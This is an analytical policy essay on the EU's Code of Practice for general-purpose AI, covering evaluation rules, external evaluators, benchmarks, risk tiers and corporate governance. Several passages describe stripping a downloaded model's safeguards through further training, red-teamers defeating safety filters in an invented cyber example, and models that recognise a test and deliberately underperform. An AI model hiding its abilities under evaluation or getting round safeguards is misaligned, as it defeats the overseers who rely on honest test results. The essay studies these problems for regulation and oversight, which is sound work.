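All three had appeared in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisations RAND and Interface that named the Code's chairs among its main readers. Its definitions of external validity and reproducibility are almost the same as the Code's, and both texts recommend adequate sample sizes, checks of statistical power and control of confounding variables. This is good evidence that the paper influenced the Code, but not proof, because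 Paskov and colleagues drew on earlier research that the chairs could have read themselves.

The working paper also shows why external validity matters. Meta had checked whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests. But anyone could download the model and cheaply remove its safeguards through further training, so its refusals were weak evidence of how dangerous it would be after release. Under the Code, providers must test how well their safeguards withstand such attacks.

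Testers need adequate access, staff, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Where appropriate, testers should also get a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible and be able to examine its internal calculations.

### Independent evaluators

The AI Act does not require external testing. The European Commission's *Recital 114* says providers should conduct adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The Code goes further and makes external evaluation the norm. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* shows that the idea was present from the first draft. Industry bodies still called external risk assessments "burdensome" after the third draft, as Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reported, but the chairs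 kept them.

Under one of the two exceptions, a provider can do without external evaluators if it looks for qualified ones early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. This exception was probably unavoidable, since Shevlane and colleagues had described the supply of outside auditors as under-developed in 2023, but it gives providers little reason to help new evaluators enter the field.

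A provider can also do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario, score noticeably higher on short benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), or differ in any other known way that would materially raise the risk. The reference can be a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 and never went through the Code's process, if the provider knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A provider could therefore avoid an outside evaluation largely because of benchmark scores.

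Evaluators may not depend on the provider financially or take direction from it. The provider may not store or analyse their test questions without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests. In most cases, the provider must give some independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

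### "Standardised" and "state of the art"

A company's lawyers need to know before a model's release which tests will satisfy Article 55. The article requires testing to be "standardised", which suggests a fixed method every provider uses, and to reflect the "state of the art", which suggests the newest method. In an established industry the two can be the same, because a standards body writes down the best current method and revises it every few years.

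AI evaluation had nothing comparable. Paskov and colleagues found that no standards existed to ensure the quality of these tests. Changing the wording or format of questions could alter results substantially, and one science benchmark gave noisy results over ten runs even with identical wording. Researchers could offer shared software, such as Inspect from the UK AI Safety Institute and the Task Standard from the evaluation group METR. These tools help different teams run the same test in the same way, but they don't establish which test a provider should run or what score should worry it.

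The chairs kept the legal phrase's reference to the state of the art but not the word "standardised". Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. The glossary defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of these models accept as the best method, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that. Providers therefore help to set best practice, but they cannot hold back the state of the art by agreeing among themselves to do little.

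For a lawyer, "forefront" is still vague, since it could include a test that a university published the week before. The Code deals with this mainly by requiring providers to record why they chose a method and to show the AI Office their reasons on request. Providers may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. They must also update their report on a model if better evaluation methods cast serious doubt on the original assessment, so the duty can change after release.

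Paskov and colleagues wanted a group of independent researchers, possibly within the scientific panel, to maintain the standards. The Code adopted most of their criteria but did not create such a group. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code coherently. The taskforce could settle some questions of method, but its members are the companies that have to do the testing.

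### How much testing the law can demand

EU law limits open-ended duties through the principle of proportionality. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links the law's references to the state of the art to this principle and to that of precaution. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) works out what proportionality could mean for a test. The article, published in *Science*, came out of workshops that the AI Office held. Its authors include AI Office staff and researchers from RAND, SaferAI and the Joint Research Centre, and it cites judgments of the EU's Court of Justice alongside computer-science papers.

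The courts ask whether a measure is suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues turned each condition into a question about evaluations:

1. **Suitable:** does the test provide enough information about the risk? It should be realistic, able to detect changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
2. **Necessary:** is there another test that provides at least as much information with less burden? Burden includes money, computing power and staff time, and also how far the test intrudes on the company's business.
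3. **Balanced:** is the burden clearly excessive for what the test reveals, given the model's likely risk and the provider's size?

They suggest starting with tests that require few resources. If a model clearly fails an easy version of a task, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world, so the provider can stop testing. If it succeeds, or the result is unclear, harder and more realistic tests are justified. The Code also asks for more testing when quick tests give cause for concern.

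The method does not produce a number, because there is no agreed unit for the information a test provides and one test may be more realistic while another is more precise. Mougan and colleagues accept that the final choice requires a "normative judgment", which science can inform. They say regulators have some discretion in complex technical cases, so a court would probably not replace a well-reasoned choice of test with its own.

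Proportionality here mainly protects companies from excessive testing, whereas in disputes about fundamental rights, people often invoke it against an authority that restricts their freedom. The interests of people whom a model might harm are taken into account through the estimate of risk and through the precautionary principle. Mougan and colleagues use the precautionary principle to argue that testing should continue until evaluators are confident enough in that estimate.

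### An example from cyber offence

Mougan and colleagues compared three published tests using a scenario in which a provider wants to know whether its model could help criminals find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The results below are invented.

In one scenario, a small criminal group rents access to the model, connects it to ordinary hacking tools and looks for flaws in a program that many hospitals use. The provider looks at past attacks and what rival models can do, and concludes that such a group has the resources for several attempts per target.

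The provider first screens the model with HonestCyberEval, which takes few resources to run because it shows the model the sections of code that contain artificially inserted flaws. If the model failed, that would be reassuring, since real attackers get no such help. The model finds most of the flaws, so the provider learns little about how it would do without that help and continues testing.

BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but it takes effort to set up. CyberGym has a larger and more varied set of software flaws, but appears to be the most expensive of the three. For the main test, the provider chooses 200 tasks from CyberGym and gives the model the tools and number of attempts that the group in the scenario would have.

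The public version of the model solves 10 of the 200 tasks, or 5%. A version without trained refusals solves 60, or 30%. Allowing for the margin of error, the second figure is between about 24% and 36%. With only 20 tasks and the same success rate, the range would have been about 10% to 50%, too wide to be of much use. Because the safeguards make such a large difference, the provider also has to test how easily attackers can get round them.

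An independent evaluator repeats the test with better software around the model, and the model solves 70 tasks. The company's own team had slightly underestimated it.

The provider reports all the relevant results to the AI Office and explains how it ran and scored the tests and how it drew out the model's abilities. It compares the scores with those of human experts where that makes sense, and describes the risk both with its safeguards and with the model's abilities fully drawn out. It includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test so that officials can judge for themselves. It also includes any available report from the evaluator, subject to confidentiality. Whether 35% is too high depends on the limits in the provider's own safety framework.

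### What public benchmarks cover

Few outsiders can run a test as demanding as this one, so public discussion relies heavily on benchmarks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined whether popular benchmarks measure what the Code is concerned with. They reviewed the documents of five large developers, selected five widely used benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. They checked a language model's labels against those that people had given a sample of 597 questions, then used the model to match the benchmark questions to the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of risk.

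On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned its lack of reliability. No question in the six benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own. All three belong to "loss of control", which every signatory must assess.

The finding is limited because Prandi and colleagues looked mostly at general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which are not designed to detect dangerous abilities, and left out coding benchmarks. Developers also run specialised tests that were not in the sample, and the Code does not require a separate test for each source of risk it lists. Still, the study shows that a provider cannot meet Article 55 with the scores that usually appear in a product announcement. It also casts doubt on the "similarly safe" exception if a company relies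 on general benchmarks, though the Code requires some benchmarks that are specific to the risk.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) starts from safety benchmarks instead. Its Systemic Risk Index takes 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorts them under the Code's four compulsory risks and applies them to 18 models. The published questions may be in the models' training data, so the index counts only answers to four reworded versions of each item and a longer scenario. In that scenario, the model works as an agent, with documents, a conversation history and pressure to finish the task.

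The index scores each model's safety out of 100. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they were based on the worst answer to each item instead of the average. Emmerson and colleagues conclude that averages can hide weak behaviour.

Part of that fall would occur even if rewording had no effect. A model that gave an unsafe answer 10% of the time at random, whatever the wording, would have an average score of 90. But it would answer all five versions of an item safely only 59% of the time, so its worst-case score would be 59, a drop of 31 points due to chance alone. The worst case still matters for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can try several wordings and needs only one to work.

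Two language models did most of the grading that required judgement, and they agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. In a separate check, a person found that 83% of the altered items still tested the same harm as the original. The share was lowest for manipulation, where changing the context can easily alter what a request means.

The index mainly measures whether a model behaves safely, which is different from whether it could do serious damage. A weak model that agrees to everything gets a low score although it may pose little danger. Users can correct for this with a formula:

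score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a separate measure of the model's general capability, and w is the weight the user gives to capability. A model with s = 80 and c = 60 scores 80 if only safety counts, 57 if the two count equally, and 40 if only capability counts. Reasonable people could choose different weights, and their choice changes how models rank.

A journalist or an official could easily read too much into such a ranking. Of 21 people surveyed after trying the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent. Anthropic came first of nine developers with 73.5 points, and Mistral, which has signed the Code, came last with 17.9. These scores are not evidence that either company obeys or breaks the law, and Emmerson and colleagues do not present them as a measure of compliance.

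### Agents, and models that recognise a test

Testing an AI agent means examining a whole series of actions. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose judging agents on their planning, tool use and recovery from mistakes, as well as on the final result. Under their scheme, an agent that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20% or more gets the lowest safety rating, however well it does otherwise. They have not yet tried the scheme in practice.

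Gardhouse and colleagues open their article on agents with an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it dealt with different people, though presumably with much the same tools.

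This is again the problem of external validity, which the Code only partly solves. Testers must match the tools and software that the provider plans to connect to the model or knows customers use with similar models, but they cannot match products the provider doesn't know about. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a model has clear limits when it reaches the market and a fairly stable level of risk afterwards, which is less true of agents. They judge the Code's requirements on misuse to be much more extensive than the law's. The Code also requires providers to update their report if new tools, more computing power at run time or new uses materially weaken the case that the risk is acceptable.

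A model that can tell a test from ordinary use is harder to evaluate, because more realistic tests help only if the model cannot recognise them as tests. Shevlane and colleagues listed this ability among their nine dangerous capabilities. By 2025 the Code required providers to minimise the risk of deception during elicitation, and it defined deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming.

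Further training may help reveal a hidden ability, since a model that has learned to do its best on similar tasks has less room to hold back. Harmful tendencies are harder to detect, because a model that recognises the test and behaves well for that reason produces the same record as one that always behaves well. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advised against relying on behaviour alone and recommended studying a model's internal workings. The Code's rule on access to internal calculations makes that possible, but it applies only "as appropriate". Nobody has a standard method, either, for turning such evidence into a finding that a lawyer could use.

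### Tests of models and assessments of rights

An impact assessment for fundamental rights starts by identifying the people a system affects. It then covers which of their rights are at stake, whether interfering with those rights is justified, and how people can complain. Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires such an assessment from some organisations that use high-risk systems, mainly public bodies. In the hiring example, a test could show that a model ranks women lower than men with the same CV, but not whether a recruiter checks the ranking or whether a rejected applicant learns that software was involved.

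The Code partly provides for this kind of inquiry. Measure 3.2 covers a model's "effects" as well as its capabilities. Measure 3.1 suggests interviews, surveys and community consultations, including with vulnerable groups, and Measure 3.5 suggests regular dialogue with affected people after release. But these methods are examples from longer lists, and providers can choose others. The methods also fall outside Appendix 3, so its requirements on rigour and independent evaluators do not apply to them.

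Much of the reason is where the tests came from. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out "structural risks", which depend heavily on how AI interacts with society, because testing a model reveals less about them. The Code's chapter is similarly limited because it applies to models and not to the systems that employers and others build on them. The chairs also removed the most obvious reason for a rights assessment when they took discrimination off the compulsory list.

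A shortage of tests does not explain why the Code lets providers set discrimination aside but requires them to address loss of control. One of the six popular benchmarks in Bench-2-CoP, a public test called BBQ, consists of 58,492 questions about social bias. None of the six had a question on evading human oversight, a form of loss of control.

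## Deciding how much risk is acceptable and who answers for it

The provider decides how much risk it will accept, writes this into its safety framework and defends the decision to the AI Office. A test score does not determine whether the provider may release a model, and no rule in the Code classes the 35% in the cyber example as too high.

### How company policies became Commitment 1

AI companies wrote the first safety frameworks for themselves. METR had proposed "Responsible Scaling Policies", in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites that proposal as one of its sources. According to *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, OpenAI told the organisers of a British summit in October 2023 that it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It adopted the framework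 that year and updated it in 2025.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading developers pledged to test models before release and to stop development if they could not guarantee safety. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, note that these pledges were voluntary and came with little guidance. They say the Code's first commitment, which requires a safety framework, mirrors the policies OpenAI and Anthropic already had but adds elements such as risk thresholds set in advance.

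The chairs had said openly that they were building on company practice, so this influence is well documented, but its extent is less clear. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies for most measures in a draft of the safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless judged that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". Both can be right, because a passage in a policy does not show that the company does everything the measure requires. The Code asks companies to compare test results with capability thresholds and to estimate the actual risk, but according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, they typically did only the first.

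The Code in turn became the main source for a sample framework that METR (2025) published, with example wording and blanks to fill in. The framework also draws, to a lesser extent, on existing company policies.

### Tiers, margins and the decision to proceed

The acceptance procedure in the European Commission's copy of the safety chapter has five main steps:

1. **Define risk tiers.** For each systemic risk, the provider describes measurable levels of capability. It can add other measures, such as the model's tendencies. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers.
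2. **Match safeguards to tiers.** The framework outlines what protection the provider would need at each level.
3. **Add a safety margin.** The margin allows for tests that underestimate the model, for later improvements and for safeguards that fail.
4. **Compare the evidence with the tiers.** The provider decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
5. **Proceed, mitigate or stop.** If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider must act before going further. It can add safeguards and repeat the assessment, restrict access, or keep the model off the market.

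The Code requires tiers for the four specified risks. For any other risk, a provider can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Code gives no method for adding risks together, so a provider has to find its own way to combine, say, a "moderate" risk of manipulation with a score on a cyber test.

The cyber example, again with invented figures, shows how the steps fit together. Before testing, the provider defined four tiers by the share of the 200 tasks that the model solves without its trained refusals.

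| Tier | Tasks solved | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20% | Routine monitoring |
| 2 | 20% to under 40% | Trained refusals and a filter on requests |
| 3 | 40% to under 70% | As for tier 2, and people trying to defeat the safeguards solve under 10% of the tasks |
| 4 | 70% or more | No release |

The model scored 35%, which is in tier 2. The provider adds a margin of ten percentage points. Five are for abilities the testers may have missed, since the outside evaluator had already got a score five points higher than the company's own team did. The other five are for improvements after release, such as better tools. The total of 45% puts the model in tier 3.

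The provider therefore hires people to attack the public version's safeguards. They raise its score from 5% to 18%, above the limit of 10%, so the provider postpones the release, adds a second filter and restricts some cyber functions to customers it has checked. In a new round of attacks, the score is 6%. The provider adds three points for methods that attackers have not yet found, which brings the score to 9%, and releases the model.

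If the provider had started tier 3 at 50% instead of 40%, the same model would have stayed in tier 2. The provider could then have released it with the original safeguards, which attackers overcame often enough to solve 18% of the tasks. The provider would have had to justify the 50% threshold, but the Code gives officials no figure to compare it with.

### OpenAI's framework beside the Code

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations, including California's law on frontier AI. For EU purposes, the document is a public summary of the full framework that signatories must give to the AI Office, so anything missing from the right-hand column below may be in the full version.

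| The Code's requirement | OpenAI's public summary |
|---|---|
| Trigger points for quicker tests | May include the release of an updated model, or signs that a model's risks have changed |
| Measurable tiers for the four specified risks | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control; none for manipulation |
| Outline of the safeguards needed at each tier | General description, not divided by tier |
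| Forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | None |
| Safety margin | Treats a one-time test of capabilities as a lower bound; has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out |
| Criteria for accepting risk | "Holistic judgment" on whether a model has reached a threshold; no release if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Whether and how outside input affects the decision | OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, for example on whether safeguards are sufficient |
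| Who is responsible for managing risk | The board of OpenAI Ireland has oversight; further detail is in the Preparedness Framework |
| Process for updates | Assessment at least every 12 months; board-level oversight of material changes |

Manipulation is the most obvious gap. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for influence operations, which may be visible only when many accounts act together. But manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, and the Code allows alternatives to tiers only for other risks. Its recitals do support other methods if a provider can show that they are at least as safe and more efficient, but an exploratory approach is unlikely to have produced that evidence yet.

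The Code has still changed what OpenAI writes. The company had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but it included manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators. That document's definitions of cyber and weapons risks repeat the Code almost word for word. Other parts come from America, such as the definition of systemic risk, which includes contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident and closely matches California's statute.

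The tiers are defined in words. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives people with basic training "meaningful" help to make a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is useful because it keeps a model from dropping to a lower tier when competitors start to offer the same help. But measuring "meaningful" help requires a test and a score. OpenAI says it sets performance levels for its tests in advance, but the summary does not give them.

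Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described how the company had strengthened its practices "in line with the EU framework". It listed testing before release, outside red-teamers, the reports OpenAI publishes with major models, and the company's two frameworks. Its main example was a trusted-access programme in cybersecurity that gives legitimate defenders advanced models while trying to limit misuse. The statement explains how OpenAI thinks it meets the Code, but outsiders cannot use it to check compliance because it contains no test results, tiers or margins.

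OpenAI is one of the 21 companies on the European Commission's main list of signatories, so its document does not necessarily represent those of the others.

### A calculation or a justification

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which looks to an engineer like an instruction to calculate. Aircraft engineers can use long records of similar parts to estimate how often a new part will fail, but developers of advanced AI have no comparable record of the disasters they are trying to prevent.

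Suppose the provider in the cyber example tried to estimate the yearly damage from attacks on hospitals, before it improved its safeguards. It could multiply four numbers:

expected damage = criminal groups × share that defeat the safeguards × success rate × cost per attack

With 20 groups, a 10% chance of defeating the safeguards, a 35% success rate and €50 million per attack, the estimate is €35 million a year. With 200 groups and a 50% chance of defeating the safeguards, it is €1.75 billion. Both sets of guesses might seem reasonable, yet the estimates differ by a factor of 50. Only the 35% comes from a test, and that test used practice tasks instead of real hospitals.

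The Code does not require such a calculation. Providers must estimate probability and severity, but they can do so in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or with a grid that combines the two. They must then give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including their safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the example, one such condition would be someone publishing a reliable way to bypass the new filter.

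The Code keeps the idea of acceptable risk but makes calculating that risk largely optional. Lawyers know how to review a company's written justification for the risk it accepts. An official or a judge can ask whether the company considered the relevant evidence, applied its own criteria and gave reasons that support its conclusion. Engineers have more reason to be dissatisfied, because two companies could write equally careful justifications for very different levels of danger.

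The rules for AI systems raise a similar problem. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, trace the Act's definition of risk to a technical tradition that assumes risk can be calculated, although many of the interests the Act protects, such as dignity and a fair trial, are qualitative. They think this definition can be reconciled with those interests if regulators consider severity first and balance potential harm against a system's purpose and the burden of regulation. They consider the choice of method political, but argue that some methods are incompatible with protecting fundamental rights.

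### Who should set the limit

Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that control the method use it to get their products into a lower risk category. They were writing about AI systems, but a provider that sets its own tiers for a general-purpose model has a similar incentive.

Five MEPs, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, accused the Commission of allowing last-minute changes that weakened the final Code's provisions on risk assessment and mitigation, according to *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

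After enforcement began, Martino Lena (2026) argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office was enforcing rules whose key terms still depended partly on providers' own criteria. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposed a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

Martino Lena also wrote that providers do not have to disclose such choices as decisions. That is too strong for companies that follow the Code, because they must justify their acceptance criteria in the framework, keep track of key decisions and explain their choice of methods if the AI Office asks. The objection is fairer when applied to disclosure to the public, who may see only summaries.

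Even the AI Office may struggle to compare what providers submit. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the safety organisation GovAI, found that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also found that evaluations cover trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases, although these programmes can change the risk.

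In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and likewise found detailed structures for risk assessment but too little practical guidance. They describe the Code's trigger points purely as compute thresholds, but providers can also define them by time or stage of development.

In the Code's defence, no regulator had a better figure for acceptable risk. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from the 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. If the chairs had invented a limit for a cyber test in 2025, it would have looked precise without being well founded, and the test might soon have become too easy for new models.

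That is a better reason for having no single limit than for leaving companies as much freedom as the Code does. California fixed a level of severity, even though nobody can reliably estimate the probability of reaching it. The AI Office could also ask providers to report results in the same format and against the same baseline. It could then see which company tolerates much more risk than the others, even without knowing what level of risk is right.

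### Four responsibilities

Lawyers and risk specialists had an easier task in deciding who should answer for these judgements. Commitment 8 requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities across the company. Its first measure also describes one arrangement that is enough to comply:

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
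| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management and check it | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board or an independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | For example, a chief audit executive, supported by internal audit |

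Many banks divide responsibility in a similar way. The people who take risks manage them, a separate risk department checks their work, and auditors check both. If a company adopts the Code's arrangement in full, as appropriate for its models' risks, the Code presumes that the company has met the measure. A company that organises itself differently has to show that its own arrangement works.

On 28 October 2026, the EU Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret these rules. The catalogue lists DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, as the author and names no individuals. The study focuses on the four responsibilities because they needed the most clarification.

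The paper interprets Commitment 8 as a lawyer would interpret a statute, by its wording, its context in the Code and related law, and its purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that an interpretation should allow a rule to achieve its aim. It then describes how the rules reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses both analyses to derive priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities.

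A simple example, not taken from the study, shows how these methods work together. Suppose a large developer wants its head of product to be its chief risk officer as well. The wording of the model arrangement rules this out, because the executive who monitors risk "must not also be responsible" for the activities that produce it. The context supports a strict reading, since the Code omits this ban from its simpler version for small companies and separately provides for independent risk staff. The purpose also supports it, because someone under pressure to launch a product is poorly placed to check whether the launch is safe. If it combined the roles, the developer would lose the presumption and need strong evidence that some other arrangement kept the checks independent.

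A risk specialist would probably reach the same answer from experience with conflicts of interest. The two kinds of expertise can be combined here because neither depends on knowing the probability of a catastrophe. An official can check who holds each role, whom that person reports to and whether they also hold a conflicting job.

This is the most successful joint work on the Code, although the evidence is more about methods than about the people involved. The working group on internal governance covered the subject of Commitment 8, and none of its chairs held a post in law. Legal analysis of this depth came 15 months after the final text. The catalogue doesn't name the study's authors, so readers can't tell from it whether lawyers and risk specialists wrote the study together. There is also no evidence yet that the checklist has changed a company's decision to release a model.

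Oversight is the only responsibility that OpenAI's public summary clearly assigns, and it goes to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary. The Dublin board may be legally responsible for OpenAI's models in Europe while colleagues in California make most of the technical decisions. The AI Office would need to know what information the directors receive and whether they can delay a release.

The rest of Commitment 8 is meant to make these responsibilities work in practice. The company has to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of one include staff who feel able to raise concerns and no retaliation against those who report risks to the authorities, but these are examples rather than separate duties. Soder and Prović point out that the chairs removed earlier provisions on whistleblowers and referred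 instead to the existing EU directive, which probably does not protect employees in the United States.

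## The Code's legal authority and its enforcement

The Commission can fine a company for breaching the AI Act, but not merely for breaking a promise it made in the Code. How much the Code matters therefore depends on how closely officials and courts connect its detailed measures to the briefly worded duties in Articles 53 and 55.

### What signing gives a provider

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes of practice. The Office and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, must ensure that a code covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and others, such as civil society and academics, may support the work. The article contains no rules on who writes the text or how the writers settle disagreements.

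Providers of general-purpose models can show compliance in three ways:

| Route | Who writes the text | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (none ready yet) | European standardisation organisations | Presumption of conformity on the points the standard covers |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, in a process the AI Office organised | The provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance |
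| The provider's own method | The provider | The provider must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses |

Legal commentators have blurred the difference between the first two routes. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, a March 2025 article, said that signatories could use an adequate code as a presumption of conformity. But Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act grant that presumption only for compliance with harmonised standards.

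Signing still has practical advantages. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Other providers could expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about their methods. The guidelines suggest that these providers compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

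Suppose two companies release similar models that could help with cyberattacks, and only one has signed the Code. If neither hires an outside evaluator, neither has automatically breached Article 55. But the signatory has broken a commitment, unless one of the Code's exceptions applies, and can no longer rely on the Code on this point. The other company can cite Recital 114, which accepts internal testing, though it has to persuade the Commission that its own tests were good enough.

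Until the July 2026 amendment, the Commission could have made the Code more binding by giving it "general validity" through an implementing act. It never used this power, and the law did not define the term. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compared one possible reading to German labour law, under which the state can extend a collective agreement to every employer in a sector. On that reading, a company that refused to sign the Code might have had to follow it anyway.

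### Did the drafters go beyond the law?

The most direct legal case against the Code's drafting was *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) by Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law. He published it four weeks after the third draft and objected to both the procedure and the content.

On procedure, Ebers compared the Code with harmonised standards. A 2012 EU regulation governs how standards bodies work, and the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. Ebers expected the Court to treat the Code the same way. Yet no comparable rules governed the Code's drafting, Parliament had no part in it, and many of the academics in charge, whose technical ability he did not question, had no legal expertise or experience of standardisation.

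Much of this criticism is accurate. Article 56 gives Parliament no role, which is one reason MEPs and former negotiators had to write to the Commission. The chairs also made policy choices, most obviously when they decided which risks every signatory must assess. Ebers went too far in saying that member states had no oversight, because they sit on the AI Board. His comparison with standards depended partly on the Commission adopting the Code through an implementing act, which it never did.

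*The AI Act's GPAI Code* argued that the hidden policy choices lay instead in the discretion that vague terms such as "adequacy" and "general validity" gave the AI Office. That concern is about officials, who do answer to elected politicians, if only indirectly. The article also proposed splitting the Code into separate codes for intellectual property, transparency and risk, so that disputes over one would not delay the others. The final Code has three chapters divided in much the same way, but the working groups were already divided similarly, so the article may not have influenced it.

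On content, Ebers identified three measures in the third draft that he could not find in the AI Act or in copyright law. The final text, published three months later, kept two of them:

- **External evaluators:** The draft required outside assessment of systemic risks before release. The final Code still does, with exceptions.
- **Other people's web crawlers:** The draft required reasonable efforts to find out whether protected content from third parties had been collected by a crawler that obeyed robots.txt, the file in which websites tell crawlers what to avoid. The chairs dropped this measure.
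- **Infringing outputs:** The draft required steps against products that repeatedly generate copyright-infringing material. The final Code still requires safeguards against infringing outputs, and terms of use that prohibit infringement.

Ebers was therefore right that the Code contains measures the law does not spell out. Whether this is overreach depends on what a code is for. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* argued that codes can also record good practice and let companies volunteer for more than the legal minimum. It suggested a "clear firewall" between voluntary commitments and measures for legal compliance, so that a company would not face enforcement for missing a voluntary commitment. The final Code has no such division, and its measures on external evaluation are, like the others, ways of complying with Article 55.

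Ebers also warned that the Commission may not use an implementing act to amend or supplement a law. The Commission avoided this problem by assessing the Code instead of adopting it. But this route involved less formal scrutiny, because a committee of member states would have voted on an implementing act.

### The case for the procedure

Defenders of the drafting can point to the roughly 1,000 participants, the assessment by the Commission and member states, and the lack of any ready standard.

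The number of participants is the weakest of these answers. Many people could comment, and public consultation can improve a text, but this does not show that anyone had authorised the chairs to choose between their comments. The model providers also had better access than most participants.

The official assessment is a better answer, because it left the final decision to public bodies. The Commission and the AI Board confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But they did so only three weeks after the Code was published and one day before the duties began. If they had rejected it, providers would have started with no agreed guidance, so the two bodies had a strong reason to accept it.

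A code was needed quickly because there were no standards. Ebers himself described the discussions in the standards bodies as early and mostly informal. Waiting for standards would have meant either enforcing "state of the art" without defining it or postponing the duties, as legislators later did for high-risk systems. The Commission could have written its own common rules, which would have made political responsibility clearer, but its officials would have needed much the same outside expertise.

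### Who signed

The five MEPs who complained of last-minute changes in July 2025 also objected to the removal of provisions on public transparency. They worried that the Code had become too weak, while some companies refused to sign it because they thought it was too strong.

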